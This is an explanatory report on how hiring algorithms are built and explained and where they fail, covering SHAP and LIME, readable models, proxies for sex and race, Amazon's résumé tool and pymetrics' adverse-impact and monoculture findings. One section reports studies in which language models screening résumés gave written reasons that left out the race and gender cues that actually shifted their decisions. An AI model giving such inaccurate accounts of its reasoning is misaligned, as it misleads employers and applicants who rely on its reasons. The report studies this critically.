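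Equally good models don't disagree about every applicant. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that such models agreed more on the cases they were more likely to get right. An employer could train its model twenty times on different samples of its records and compare each applicant's scores. If an applicant falls below the cut-off all twenty times, the employer can at least say that the rejection didn't depend on which sample was used. If she passes eleven times and fails nine, it would be more honest to admit that the data can't distinguish her from the people who got interviews. The employer might then review her application by hand or pick at random among the borderline cases.

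The researchers had each of the three firms' models score every application. An applicant's highest score was on average 22 percentage points above the one from the firm she had applied to. Part of that gap arises because people stay longer at some firms than at others, but it was still 15 points after the researchers adjusted the models to the same average. If the models are right, many low scorers would have looked better to another employer, though nobody has tested this by placing those applicants at the other firms and tracking whether they stayed.

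### Compared with what?

Defenders of these systems can reply that human recruiters are no easier to understand. An applicant to the Fortune 500 firm in *Hiring as Exploration* could miss an interview because her résumé happened to go to a strict screener, which is arbitrary in much the same way as the choice between two forests. A recruiter will usually give a reason if asked, and it will sound more sensible than 4,000 yes/no questions, but it may not be the real reason.

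That's a fair reply, but a strict screener affects only the applications that reach her, and a rejected applicant may meet a more generous one next time. Firm C received 118,264 of the later applications in the Mexican data. If it scored them all with one model, an accident in that model's training would affect each in the same way.

Programmers can also avoid much of the opacity by choosing a simpler model. The four-group tree from the 80 hires fits on a business card, and a lasso that keeps eight features out of a hundred isn't much harder to read. A regression with 42 questions takes longer to read, and its weights need careful interpretation when the answers overlap. The forests are much harder to read, and a network that scores recorded video is harder still.

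Rudin (2025), a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for readable models in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. Breiman thought that accurate models generally had to be complicated. Rudin replies that when outcomes are noisy, many different models predict about equally well. Simple functions can imitate complicated ones fairly closely, so a large collection of good models will probably include some simple ones.

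She had seen this while predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, and because the power company's engineers could read the regression, they could point out problems in the data. The payroll clerk could likewise point out problems in the warehouse's data, given a model they could read.

Staying in a job looks like a noisy outcome, so Rudin's argument ought to apply. But the Mexican study found that its models disagreed widely and that the forests were far more accurate than logistic regression, and by her reasoning those two findings shouldn't normally occur together. There may be a readable model that does nearly as well, but nobody has found it because the only readable family in the comparison was logistic regression, which Rudin considers too simple for many problems. The models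 trained on half the data may disagree mainly because each had so few people to learn from. Or the forests may prove less accurate in a stricter test. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, are less optimistic than Rudin. They accept that choosing a readable model can sometimes mean giving up accuracy, and think it better to face that trade-off openly.

A programmer can rerun a model on the same applicant, which is a clear advantage over testing a recruiter, who would remember the résumé. Changing the rejected applicant's 42 answers one at a time gives 168 new scores, and changing them two at a time gives another 13,776. This works only if the vendor has kept the exact version that scored the applicant, and Bloomberg Law quotes an employment lawyer, Heather Morgan, as saying that some of these algorithms are always changing. With the right version,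 the programmer might find that a 4 on question 17 would have put the applicant above the cut-off. That finding would apply only to this forest, since one trained on the other half of the records might have lowered the applicant's score for the same change.

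## What explanation methods recover and what they miss

Explanation methods run a model, like the programmer's forest, on real or altered applicants and reduce the results to something short enough to read, such as one number per question. The decision tree from the 80 past hires is a good place to try them because we already know everything it does. It predicts an 80 percent chance of staying for people who said yes to neither question, 70 percent for those who said yes to both, 30 percent for those who said yes only to B, and 20 percent for those who said yes only to A.

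### Which questions matter overall

*Feature importance* ranks features by how much the model depends on them across everyone it scores. To measure it for question B, the programmer can shuffle the 80 answers to B, keep the answers to A unchanged and score everyone again. The tree's AUC falls from 0.775 to about 0.53 on average. Shuffling A instead lowers it to 0.50, so the tree depends on both questions to about the same degree.

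Software for tree models often reports a quicker measure, which adds up how much each feature's splits reduced impurity. By this measure, B is 25 times as important as A, because the tree happened to split on A first and that split barely reduced impurity. If the tree had split on B first, B's importance would have been zero and A would have had all of it, even though both trees give every applicant the same score.

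Neither measure has a sign, so someone who learns that B is important still doesn't know whether a yes is good or bad. For this tree, there is no general answer.

### A simple model around one applicant

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", explains a model's score for one applicant at a time. It makes altered copies of her data, runs the model on them and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores, giving more influence to the copies most like the original. The weights in the sum are the explanation. The method relies on the assumption that even a complicated model is roughly linear for applicants similar to her, just as a short piece of a curve is nearly straight.

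Someone has to decide how quickly a copy's influence drops as its answers change. Take the applicant who said yes to both questions. Suppose a copy with one changed answer counts k times as much as the original, and a copy with two changed answers counts k² times as much. The best-fitting sum then gives a yes to each question the following effect on her score, in percentage points:

| k | Yes to A | Yes to B |
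|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +31 | +41 |
| 0.5 | +7 | +17 |
| 1 | −10 | 0 |

According to the first row, both answers helped her a lot. According to the last, A hurt her and B made no difference. The applicant and the tree are the same in every row, and neither determines the right k.

The weighted sum is a second model that approximates the first. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such an approximation must be wrong in some cases. If it always matched the original, the employer could use it instead. If it matches for 90 percent of applicants, the other 10 percent get a false explanation and can't tell that it is false.

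A stand-in can also match a model's scores while using different information. Rudin's example is models that predict reoffending, which typically use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both, someone could build a fairly accurate stand-in that uses race, and its "explanation" would include a factor the original model never received. Similarly, a summary of a hiring model might show that older applicants score lower, even if the model has no ages in its data. The employer should want to know that, but it describes a pattern in the scores, not how the model computes them. Rudin would call such results "summary statistics" or "trends".

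### Dividing a score among the answers

SHAP, probably the best-known explanation method, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing out winnings among players who cooperate. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between one applicant's score and the average score. Each feature's share is its *attribution*:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

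The sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't include feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and n is the total number of features. v(S) is the model's average prediction when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do in a reference group. The formula is equivalent to revealing the applicant's features one at a time, recording how much the average prediction changes when feature i is revealed, and averaging that change over every possible order.

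With two questions there are only two orders. Let the reference group contain equal numbers of all four combinations, so the average prediction is 50 percent. For the applicant who said yes to both:

- If A comes first, the prediction moves from 50 to 45 percent, the average of 20 and 70. Revealing B then takes it to 70. A gets −5 and B gets +25.
- If B comes first, the prediction stays at 50, the average of 30 and 70. Revealing A then takes it to 70. B gets 0 and A gets +20.

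Averaging the two orders gives A +7.5 points and B +12.5, which together make up the 20 points between her score and the average. The same calculation works for everyone else:

| Answered yes to | Score | Attribution of A | Attribution of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | +17.5 | +12.5 |
| B only | 30% | −7.5 | −12.5 |
| A only | 20% | −17.5 | −12.5 |
| Both | 70% | +7.5 | +12.5 |

Answering yes to B raises the score of the applicant who also said yes to A by 12.5 points, and lowers the score of the applicant who said no to A by the same amount. If the programmer ignores the signs and averages each column, both questions come out at 12.5. This correctly shows that B matters, but neither applicant can learn from it whether answering yes to B helped or hurt them.

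Unlike LIME's weights, exact Shapley attributions always add up to the score, but they still don't show how a different answer would have changed it. The applicant who said yes to both gets +12.5 for B, but if she had said no to B, her score would have dropped 50 points to 20 percent. Changing A would have lowered her score by 40 points, though its attribution is 7.5.

The attributions also depend on the reference group. If the programmer compares the same applicant only with people who said yes to A, A's attribution drops to zero and B's rises to +25. Both sets of numbers are correct, because each is relative to a different group.

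### What change would have passed

A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change that would have altered the decision. Suppose the cut-off is 60 percent and an applicant who said yes only to B asks what would have got her through. Saying yes to A as well would have raised her score from 30 to 70 percent, and saying no to B would have raised it to 80. If she had made both changes, she would have said yes only to A and scored 20 percent, the lowest possible score.

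The programmer can check a counterfactual by running the model again, so it doesn't have the accuracy problem that Rudin sees in stand-in models. But there are usually several counterfactuals, and the applicant sees only the ones that somebody picked. Each counterfactual also holds only for the model it was tested on, and an equally accurate model might need a different change.

Whether a counterfactual is useful advice depends on the feature. A rejected applicant who learns that she needed ten more months of experience can go and get it, though this will help only if the employer still uses the same model ten months later. If she learns that she needed to answer yes to question A, she can say yes next time without meaning it, which would raise her score without making her any more likely to stay.

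### Attributions from three real forests

An exact Shapley calculation on 42 separate questions would need the average prediction for each of more than four trillion possible sets of revealed answers. *Learning about Markets from Models* reduces the number of sets to 128 by treating each of the seven traits as one player, with its six answers and their total always revealed together.

They then estimated the attributions from 500 random draws for each trait and application. For each draw, the computer picks another application at random from the 172,242 later ones and replaces its answers on some traits with the applicant's. It then records how much the forest's prediction changes when it also replaces the answers on the trait under study. The seven attributions should add up to the gap between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction. With 500 draws, the sum was off by about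 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points on average.

When signs are ignored, collaboration had the largest average attribution across the three firms, at 3.65 percentage points for Firm A, 4.15 for Firm B and 4.72 for Firm C. Emotional control was slightly higher than collaboration at Firm A, at 3.76 points, but was only 3.09 at Firm C. Diligence was among the least important traits.

The firms' forests were slightly similar in which traits had large attributions, but not in whether a trait raised or lowered a given applicant's prediction. When the researchers compared the signed attributions that two firms' forests gave the same applicants for the same trait, the average correlation was −0.07. If an applicant's collaboration answers raised her prediction at one firm, they were no more likely than anyone else's to raise it at another. The bar chart of average attributions can't show this, for the same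 reason that the averages for A and B couldn't.

These draws also create imaginary applicants who combine one person's answers about rules with another's about ethics. If real people rarely answer that way, the forest had almost no training data on such combinations, yet the attribution depends partly on its predictions for them. Some versions of SHAP avoid this by filling in the missing answers only from people who resemble the applicant, but those versions can credit features the model doesn't use. If each person gave the same answer to questions 5 and 6 and the model used only question 5, the two questions would split the credit.

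### What a higher score would go with

The researchers' second analysis compares people's estimated retention at their current score on a trait with their estimated retention at a score 0.25 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1. It holds the other six traits constant. The estimates use the recorded outcomes of the 8,119 hires and include a correction for errors in the forests. There are 105 estimates, one for each combination of seven traits, five groups of starting scores and three firms.

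Forty-seven of them carry a warning, which means that some combination of answers hardly varied in at least one of the samples behind the estimate, so the data provide little support for it. The comparison also leaves out anyone whose score was already above 0.75. For safety at work, that was three quarters of the later applicants.

The analysis did not establish a difference between firms in how a higher score for collaboration, the trait with the largest average attribution, relates to retention, though it could have missed a modest difference because of noise in the data. Across all seven traits, 13 of 105 comparisons between pairs of firms showed a difference too large to attribute to chance, but nine of those 13 used an estimate with a warning. Three of the other four are the emotional-control differences between the coffee chain and the clothing chain.

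People could easily misread an attribution. At Firm C, the 16,029 applicants with the lowest eligible ethics scores had an average ethics attribution of +8.63 points, because the forest predicted higher retention for people with their answers. A manager who saw "ethics: +8.63" would probably assume that they had done well on ethics. The second analysis estimated that their retention would be 6.64 points lower at a higher ethics score, though this estimate has a warning and comes from a partly different calculation.

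The researchers caution that a positive attribution doesn't mean raising the score would raise retention. Even the second analysis measures only an association, so it doesn't show that training people to collaborate would make them stay.

Attributions also reflect any problems in the forest. If a forest identifies a site from how people there fill in the form, the attributions will present the site's turnover as an effect of collaboration or emotional control. The margins of error on the average attributions wouldn't reveal this, because the researchers calculated them with the forests held fixed. For the same reason, those margins don't include how much the attributions might change if the firm retrained its forest on different hires.

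### Models built to be readable

Instead of trying to explain such models, Rudin proposes training ones that people can read. The programmer limits the model's form before training, for example by allowing only a few features, requiring that more experience never lower a score, or giving each answer a fixed number of points. People can then see from the model itself how it produces a score, without relying on a separate approximation that could be wrong.

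Rudin calls it a "myth" that readable models necessarily predict less well, which is the usual objection to them. She says that when the data consist of meaningful features, rather than raw images or sound, there is often no significant difference once the data are properly prepared. In the New York manhole project, the methods she tried differed by at most 1 percent.

She also compares COMPAS, a commercial model that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, with a list of three rules based on age and past crimes. She reports that the three rules are just as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. But a company can't easily charge for each use of such a short list of rules, which gives vendors, including those that sell hiring scores, a reason not to look for one.

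Readable models also make it easier to account for information missing from the data. Suppose a warehouse manager knows that an applicant's sister already works there and will drive her in every day. To decide how much weight to give this, the manager needs to know whether the score already reflects the applicant's commute, which he can look up if the model is a points table.

Evidence from hiring data supports both sides. In Chalfin and colleagues' study of which teachers to keep after a trial period, the penalised weighted sum beat the forests. Cowgill recovered most of his complicated model's productivity benefit with a few weighted variables.

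In the Mexican data, by contrast, the forest models were far more accurate than logistic regression. If that advantage holds up, it seriously weakens the claim that choosing a readable model doesn't reduce accuracy.

However, the researchers could also have tried a points table with a separate value for each of the five answers to each question. It could capture curved relationships and would need only 210 numbers. Adding a five-by-five grid for each of the ten most useful pairs of questions would bring the total to 460, which a patient person could check in an afternoon, while the whole model for the 80 hires is a single two-by-two grid.

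If a table like this had an AUC of 0.85 on the Mexican data, Rudin would have a strong case. If it reached only 0.60, the employer would have to choose between a model it can read and a forest whose accuracy still needs checking. The table could also help with that check. If a few pairs of questions accounted for most of the table's accuracy, someone at the firm might recognise the pattern as the way one recruiter's groups fill in the form.

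### Whether people find the faults

An explanation is useful to an employer only if its staff can use it. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, tested this with 410 human resources managers in Germany. They recreated part of a real vendor's dashboard, which ranked one candidate first although her skills matched the job less well than those of candidates below her. Each manager saw the plain version first, then a second version with one of three additions: the important features, a "what if?" counterfactual or the model's general ranking criteria.

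With all three types of explanation, managers' average ratings for qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. But the managers mostly did no better on five factual questions about the dashboard. With the ranking criteria, scores fell among managers with low, medium and high self-rated knowledge of AI. With counterfactuals, scores fell from 2.93 to 2.36 out of five in the low-knowledge group and didn't change clearly in the others.

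The only clear gain was among managers who rated their own knowledge highly and saw the important features, whose score rose from 1.98 to 3.35. Similar managers in the other two groups started higher, scoring 2.29 and 2.48 on the same plain dashboard, so part of the improvement may be due to chance. The declines are also uncertain. No group saw the plain version twice, so some managers may have scored lower because they were tired by the second round. The questions tested whether managers could read the screen, which is easier than spotting a fault in the model.

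Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, came closer to testing that. They built biases into 10,000 synthetic candidate records and gave 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard of fairness measures. The software suggested vacancies to job seekers and had not learned from anyone's job performance. Participants chose an attribute, such as age or gender, and had to name the group that fared worst.

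Forty-two of the 70 participants answered correctly, 14 gave unclear answers, often "gender" instead of "women", and 14 were wrong. Those who spent longer on the task did better, but those who understood the measures better did not. The dashboard showed which groups scored worst, so participants could find the answer without knowing what the scores meant. Their median score on a test of understanding was 40 percent before they used the dashboard and 43 percent afterwards. How well they thought they understood it was more closely related to their familiarity with such measures than to their test results.

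The employees did no better than the job seekers. A fairness dashboard can help untrained people notice that a group is losing out, but this study provides little evidence that they could work out why. Neither study tested the warehouse employer's harder task of finding the June leavers inside a forest. Researchers could usefully plant a similar fault in an outcome-trained model and test whether programmers find it faster with attributions than without.

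### When a language model gives reasons

Unlike hiring algorithms that learn from employee performance and turnover, language models that screen résumés need not have been trained on either. They can write reasons for a decision, which a random forest can't. Researchers can test those reasons by changing one detail of a résumé and running the model again.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models from 2025 on 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions. Each model wrote out its reasoning and then decided whether to interview the candidate. The researchers counted a detail as unstated if it shifted decisions but the model cited it as a reason in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision flipped.

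Gender cues that the written reasons didn't mention shifted the decisions of five of the seven models, always in favour of women. Unmentioned racial cues also shifted the decisions of five, in favour of candidates with Black-sounding names or affiliations. Interview rates differed by about 3 to 5 percentage points. One model also favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't ask for any language. The written reasons did include other details that affected the decisions, such as how close the candidate lived.

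In an earlier paper, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found larger gaps with the same résumés. The gaps were as large as 12 percentage points when they added realistic details such as a company's name or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent. The models' reasoning sounded neutral even when their decisions differed by race or gender.

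In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four language models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and found that names associated with race, ethnicity or Indian caste made little or no difference. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other results, because Karvonen and Marks saw gaps appear when they changed the surrounding details. Roy and colleagues also report that the models' justifications often didn't match their decisions, but they checked the justifications against the résumé and the screening rules, not against what had caused the decision.

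An employer could ask a language model to turn a forest's attributions into a rejection letter. The letter would be easier to read than a column of numbers, but it would have all the limits of the attributions and might include reasons that aren't in them.

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the models' internal calculations. They averaged a model's internal numbers for text about one group, subtracted the average for another group, and used the difference to locate race and gender inside the model. They then shifted the model's numbers for every résumé to the midpoint between the groups. The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The method requires labelled examples of the attribute it neutralises, so it can't find an influence that nobody has thought to look for.

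## What it means to do something nobody programmed

When a hiring model does something strange, its builders can often say truthfully that nobody programmed it to do that. They might mean only that nobody wrote the rule, even though it does what the employer asked for. They might mean that the model does something they would have forbidden. Or they might mean that they tried to prevent the result and got it anyway, perhaps without anyone noticing until somebody compared many models. Each of these has a documented case, and the cases differ a lot in what people could have done about them.

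### Browsers and job tenure

Nobody at Evolv, the company whose test Xerox used, wrote a rule about web browsers. The link between installing Chrome or Firefox and doing well in a job came from employees' records. SiliconANGLE's *Big Data Says Always Trust an Ex-Con in your Call Center* (2013) reported that Evolv wasn't sure why the link existed.

That July, Evolv announced that people who installed such browsers closed more sales and missed 15 percent fewer days of work. In the following year's paper by Rosenblat, Kneese and boyd, the 15 percent figure referred to extra time in the job instead. The fullest account is Government Executive's *People Who Use Firefox or Chrome Are Better Employees* (2015). By then Cornerstone OnDemand, a larger software company, had bought Evolv, and its researchers had studied about 50,000 people hired for customer service and sales jobs. Those who took the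 job test in a browser such as Firefox or Chrome stayed about 15 percent longer than those who used Safari or Internet Explorer. The difference was roughly the same on Macs and PCs.

The claim therefore rests on one vendor's research, which seems to have produced similar results more than once. None of these accounts includes a margin of error or makes clear whether the researchers compared people of the same age who did the same job at the same site.

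Even if the figure is exactly right, it barely helps predict how long any one person will stay. Suppose people with the default browser stay 100 days on average, people with Chrome stay 115, and everyone in a group has the same chance of leaving on any given day. A randomly chosen Chrome user would then outlast a randomly chosen user of the default browser about 53 times in 100.

Employers may never have rejected anyone because of their browser, either. Michael Housman, Cornerstone's chief analytics officer, said that clients didn't consider it when hiring because people would find that too intrusive. The Billfold's *The Subtle Economics of Facebook, Google, Firefox, and Chrome* (2015) quotes an interview in which he admits, "We don't know where the causality is." He guessed that installing a browser shows that a person makes informed choices.

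If an employer had used the browser in its model, the model would have been working as intended, because the programmer designed it to find anything that predicts whether employees stay. Patterns that nobody programmed can also help people whom managers tend to reject. SiliconANGLE reported Evolv's claim that people with criminal records outperformed others in call centres, and Xerox told MIT Technology Review that the data had led it to consider people who had been out of work for a long time.

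The programmer asked the algorithm only to find what predicts staying, but employers care about other things too. Freakonomics' *Discriminating Software* pointed out the drawback that an algorithm may treat some variables as proxies for race.

### Amazon's résumé tool

Amazon's designers got a result they didn't want. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that an Amazon team had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. His sources were five people familiar with the project.

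Amazon's recruiting tool learned from résumés rather than from employee performance or turnover. According to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), the company had received these résumés over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the team had found that the tool wasn't rating candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, writes that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and put graduates of certain women's colleges at a disadvantage.

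The team edited the tool to treat such terms as neutral. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* explains that Amazon had given up on it by early 2017 because the company couldn't be sure it wouldn't learn other ways to discriminate. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a version of the Reuters story, gives a second reason, that its results were almost random. If so, the tool wasn't worth keeping even without the bias. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

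Nobody at Amazon programmed the computer to subtract a star for women's rugby, and the team tried to stop it from doing so. But the result fits the team's instruction to learn from ten years of résumés sent mostly by men. Training on job performance might have helped, since a woman who did well as an engineer would then count as a success. It would not have guaranteed a fair result, because supervisors' ratings can be biased and the records would have covered only the women Amazon had hired.

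### How a model picks up a group it has no data on

An invented example shows why the Amazon team's worry about "other ways" was reasonable. The warehouse has 1,000 past hires, 600 men and 400 women. A supervisor on the late shift drove many of the women out, so only 40 percent of them stayed past 90 days, compared with 60 percent of the men. The model's data leaves out each person's sex but includes whether they ever worked in a care home, which is true of half the women and a tenth of the men.

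| | Worked in a care home | Didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 36 of 60 stayed | 324 of 540 stayed |
| Women | 80 of 200 stayed | 80 of 200 stayed |
| Everyone | 116 of 260 stayed (45%) | 404 of 740 stayed (55%) |

Within each sex, care work makes no difference to how long people stay. But the model uses only the bottom row, where people who did care work leave sooner. With a cut-off of 50 percent, it rejects everyone who did care work. If new applicants resemble past hires, half the women and 90 percent of the men pass.

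Care work has become a *proxy*, a feature that stands in for something the model wasn't given. It was more common in one group, and that group had worse outcomes in the records, for whatever reason, so relying on it reduced the model's error during training. Even if the employer fired the supervisor, the model would keep rejecting former care workers until someone retrained it on newer hires.

Deleting the care-work column removes one proxy for sex but leaves others. Suppose a questionnaire has yes/no questions to which 60 percent of women and 40 percent of men say yes, and the answers are otherwise unrelated. Guessing someone's sex from one answer is right 60 percent of the time. Using the majority of nine answers raises that to 73 percent, and using 41 answers raises it to about 90 percent. Real answers overlap, so they reveal less than this, but a programmer looking for a single question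 that reveals sex may not find one.

The bottom row of the table looks like an ordinary fact about retention. To see that it is really about women, she needs information the model lacks, namely which hires were women. An employer that never records sex or race therefore can't check directly for this kind of proxy.

Sometimes people recognise a likely proxy in advance, as Evolv did with commuting distance. The FTC's *Big Data* (2016), a report by the US consumer protection agency, mentions a company that left distance out of its hiring algorithm because neighbourhoods differ in their racial make-up. Leaving it out removes information that helps predict how long employees will stay. In Evolv's own figures, employees who lived within five miles of work stayed 20 percent longer, a bigger difference than the one linked to browser choice.

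### A safeguard that worked on average

The people at pymetrics, the vendor that assesses applicants with computer games, knew about proxies and tried to remove bias from each model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined what the company's models did in practice. It used records of 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. pymetrics provided the data and could ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but it could not veto the research.

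These models learn from current staff, not from records of individual hires. For each model, the employer chose at least 50 people already doing the job to play the games. The model was then trained to find differences between their play and that of random people in pymetrics's database. About 58 percent of applicants scored above 0.5, which earned them a "recommend". The researchers think employers were very likely to reject the rest.

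The games don't collect players' names, ages or races. But if most of the 50 chosen employees are White, the model may learn ways of playing that are more common among White people, whether or not they matter for the job. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the researchers, Sarah Bana guesses that something like this happened, but says the study has no evidence on causes. One game measures risk-taking by having people pop balloons, and Bana repeats a friend's remark that risk looks different to someone at the poverty line than to someone who has never missed a meal.

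pymetrics's safeguard was to restrict the training so that the finished model would treat groups similarly. Outside researchers whose study pymetrics funded inspected seven models and confirmed that the restriction was there. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't show how the models treated the people who later applied.

To find out, Bommasani and colleagues used the American test for *adverse impact*. It starts with the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who get through. Dividing a group's rate by the rate of the most selected group gives the impact ratio, and a ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, is a warning sign. A low ratio can be bad luck when few people apply, so the researchers also required a second number, z, to be at least 1.96:

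z = (difference between the two rates) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the selection rate for both groups together, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each. If a model treated the groups alike, a difference large enough to reach 1.96 in either direction would turn up about one time in 20. Two invented positions show how it works:

| | Larger position | Smaller position |
|---|---|---|
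| White applicants recommended | 180 of 300 | 72 of 120 |
| Black applicants recommended | 45 of 100 | 18 of 40 |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| z | 2.62 | 1.66 |

The selection rates are identical, 60 and 45 percent, but only the larger position counts as showing adverse impact.

For Black applicants, 772 positions had enough data to test. Of these, 136, or 17.6 percent, showed adverse impact. Under a stricter standard that accounts for the number of tests, 82 did, or 10.6 percent. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those 82. If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications would have got through. For Asian applicants, 5.3 percent of positions showed adverse impact.

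None of this appears in the overall figures. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which easily passes the four-fifths rule.

Bana explains the difference with the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, so that the two errors cancel out. Such cancelling can't explain most of the difference, because White applicants did badly enough to be flagged at only 4 of 877 positions. The presence of a few bad positions among many decent ones explains more of it. Suppose ten equally popular positions each recommend 58 percent of White applicants. Nine of them recommend 56 percent of Black applicants, and the tenth recommends 35 percent. The ratio of Black to White recommendation rates is 0.60 at the tenth position but 0.93 across all ten.

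Pymetrics's own researchers had also reported an average ratio of 0.93 between Black and White candidates for 52 earlier models, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have been below 0.80. The vendor's results and the independent ones are therefore closer than they look, and the main disagreement is over whether to judge the average or each job. Under US guidelines, each job is judged separately, and an applicant is affected by the model for the job they applied for, not by the average.

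About 60 percent of applicants have no race on record. Bommasani and colleagues believe they undercounted the problem, since they left out everyone who didn't state a race and every position where fewer than 30 people did. They are probably right about the number of people affected. The share of positions affected could be higher or lower than they found, because people who state their race may differ from those who don't. Many applicants also live outside the United States, so the American test is only a benchmark for them. The study doesn't measure whether the models picked good workers.

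### Rejected by all ten

A person can also have a problem that isn't in any single model. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10 percent of those who applied to four positions, and 4 percent of those who applied to ten, didn't get a single recommendation. Only 522 people made exactly ten applications, so the 4 percent is about 21 people. (84 percent of applicants applied only once.)

Some people will fail everywhere by bad luck, so the researchers worked out how many to expect if the decisions were independent. Suppose an applicant tries three positions that reject 50, 40 and 30 percent of applicants. If being rejected by one says nothing about the others, her chance of failing at all three is

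0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06

or 6 percent. This is the *independence baseline*. It is the same as sending a different random person to each position and asking how often all three fail.

The study's baseline uses the actual rejection rates of the positions each person applied to, but a rough estimate can assume that every position independently rejects 42 percent of applicants. In that case, about 3 percent of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would about 2 in 10,000 of those who applied to ten. The real figures, 10 percent and 4 percent, are much higher.

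However, the independence baseline is easy to exceed. If some applicants really are worse at these jobs, any consistent screener, including a careful human, will reject them more often than chance. The researchers acknowledge that they can't measure how good the applicants were. They compare their results with an earlier experiment, in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies and the rejections closely matched the baseline. But the economists had made the invented applicants about equally appealing, so there was little reason for any of them to be rejected everywhere. I would expect rejections of real applicants to depart from the baseline even if no two employers shared a vendor.

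The better evidence comes from a simulation. pymetrics took a random sample of applicants and scored 939 of them on 495 of its models. At least 52 models recommended each of them. The researchers then simulated these applicants applying to random positions of the kind that similar people had tried. An applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of getting no recommendations below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

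Pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so one bad afternoon could hurt her applications to several employers. Forty-two of the models also served more than one employer, and someone who applied to two companies with the same model probably didn't realize she had only one chance.

Hiring algorithms can reject the same applicant at every employer even though nobody programmed them to. Reading any one model, even a very short one, wouldn't reveal this pattern, because it shows up only when someone follows the applicant across employers.

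### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

People argued about whether machines could do anything unprogrammed long before anyone used them to hire. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

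This contains two claims. The first is that the machine only carries out orders, which is true of every system in this report, since training is an order to reduce the error. The second is that we have to know how to get a result before we can order it, and the browser pattern is a counterexample. People at Evolv ordered the search that found the pattern, but they could not have ordered the pattern itself because they didn't know about it beforehand.

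Alan Turing discussed Ada Lovelace's remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He said that machines often surprised him, usually because he hadn't worked out carefully enough what they would do. To the objection that this is a fact about him and not about the machine, he answered that people wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. Similarly, a programmer can have every tree of a random forest and still need to run it to get a score.

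Turing also considered how a machine that always follows its rules could change them by learning. He answered that the rules for learning stay fixed, while learning changes other rules that hold only for a time. In a hiring system, the training procedure stays fixed and changes the scoring rule. Turing expected that the machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

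Staff at pymetrics could predict to some extent how a model would treat different groups. Their predictions held for most positions but failed for 82 of the positions tested for Black applicants.

### Wiener and Samuel

In 1960 two Americans had a version of this argument in the journal *Science*, over a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. Samuel had given the program a list of features of the board that might matter, but had not specified how much each one mattered or whether it was good or bad. The program worked that out by playing, and became better at checkers than he was.

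Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, thought that machines that learn could go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this made them both useful and dangerous. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* warns that the purpose we put into a machine may only imitate the one we really have, and that because machines work faster than people think, we may not understand what went wrong until long after it matters.

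Samuel published a reply that he called a refutation. A machine has no will, he wrote, and apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer supplied.

Samuel's view fits the browser pattern well, since the goal of finding people who stay was the employer's. In a way it also fits Amazon, because the bias came from the ten years of résumés used to train the system. But the people who loaded those résumés didn't know they would lead the system to penalize the word "women's". Samuel is right about all of these cases if "put in" covers everything in the records, and wrong about all of them if it covers only what the programmers had in mind. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that the programmers could have foreseen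 or explained the results.

Wiener's first warning fits Amazon better. The team wanted good engineers but gave the computer past résumés to learn from, which were a fairly poor imitation of that purpose. pymetrics did more by making fairness part of the purpose. But it had to turn fairness into a test that a computer could apply during training, and passing that test did not guarantee that later applicants would be treated fairly at every position.

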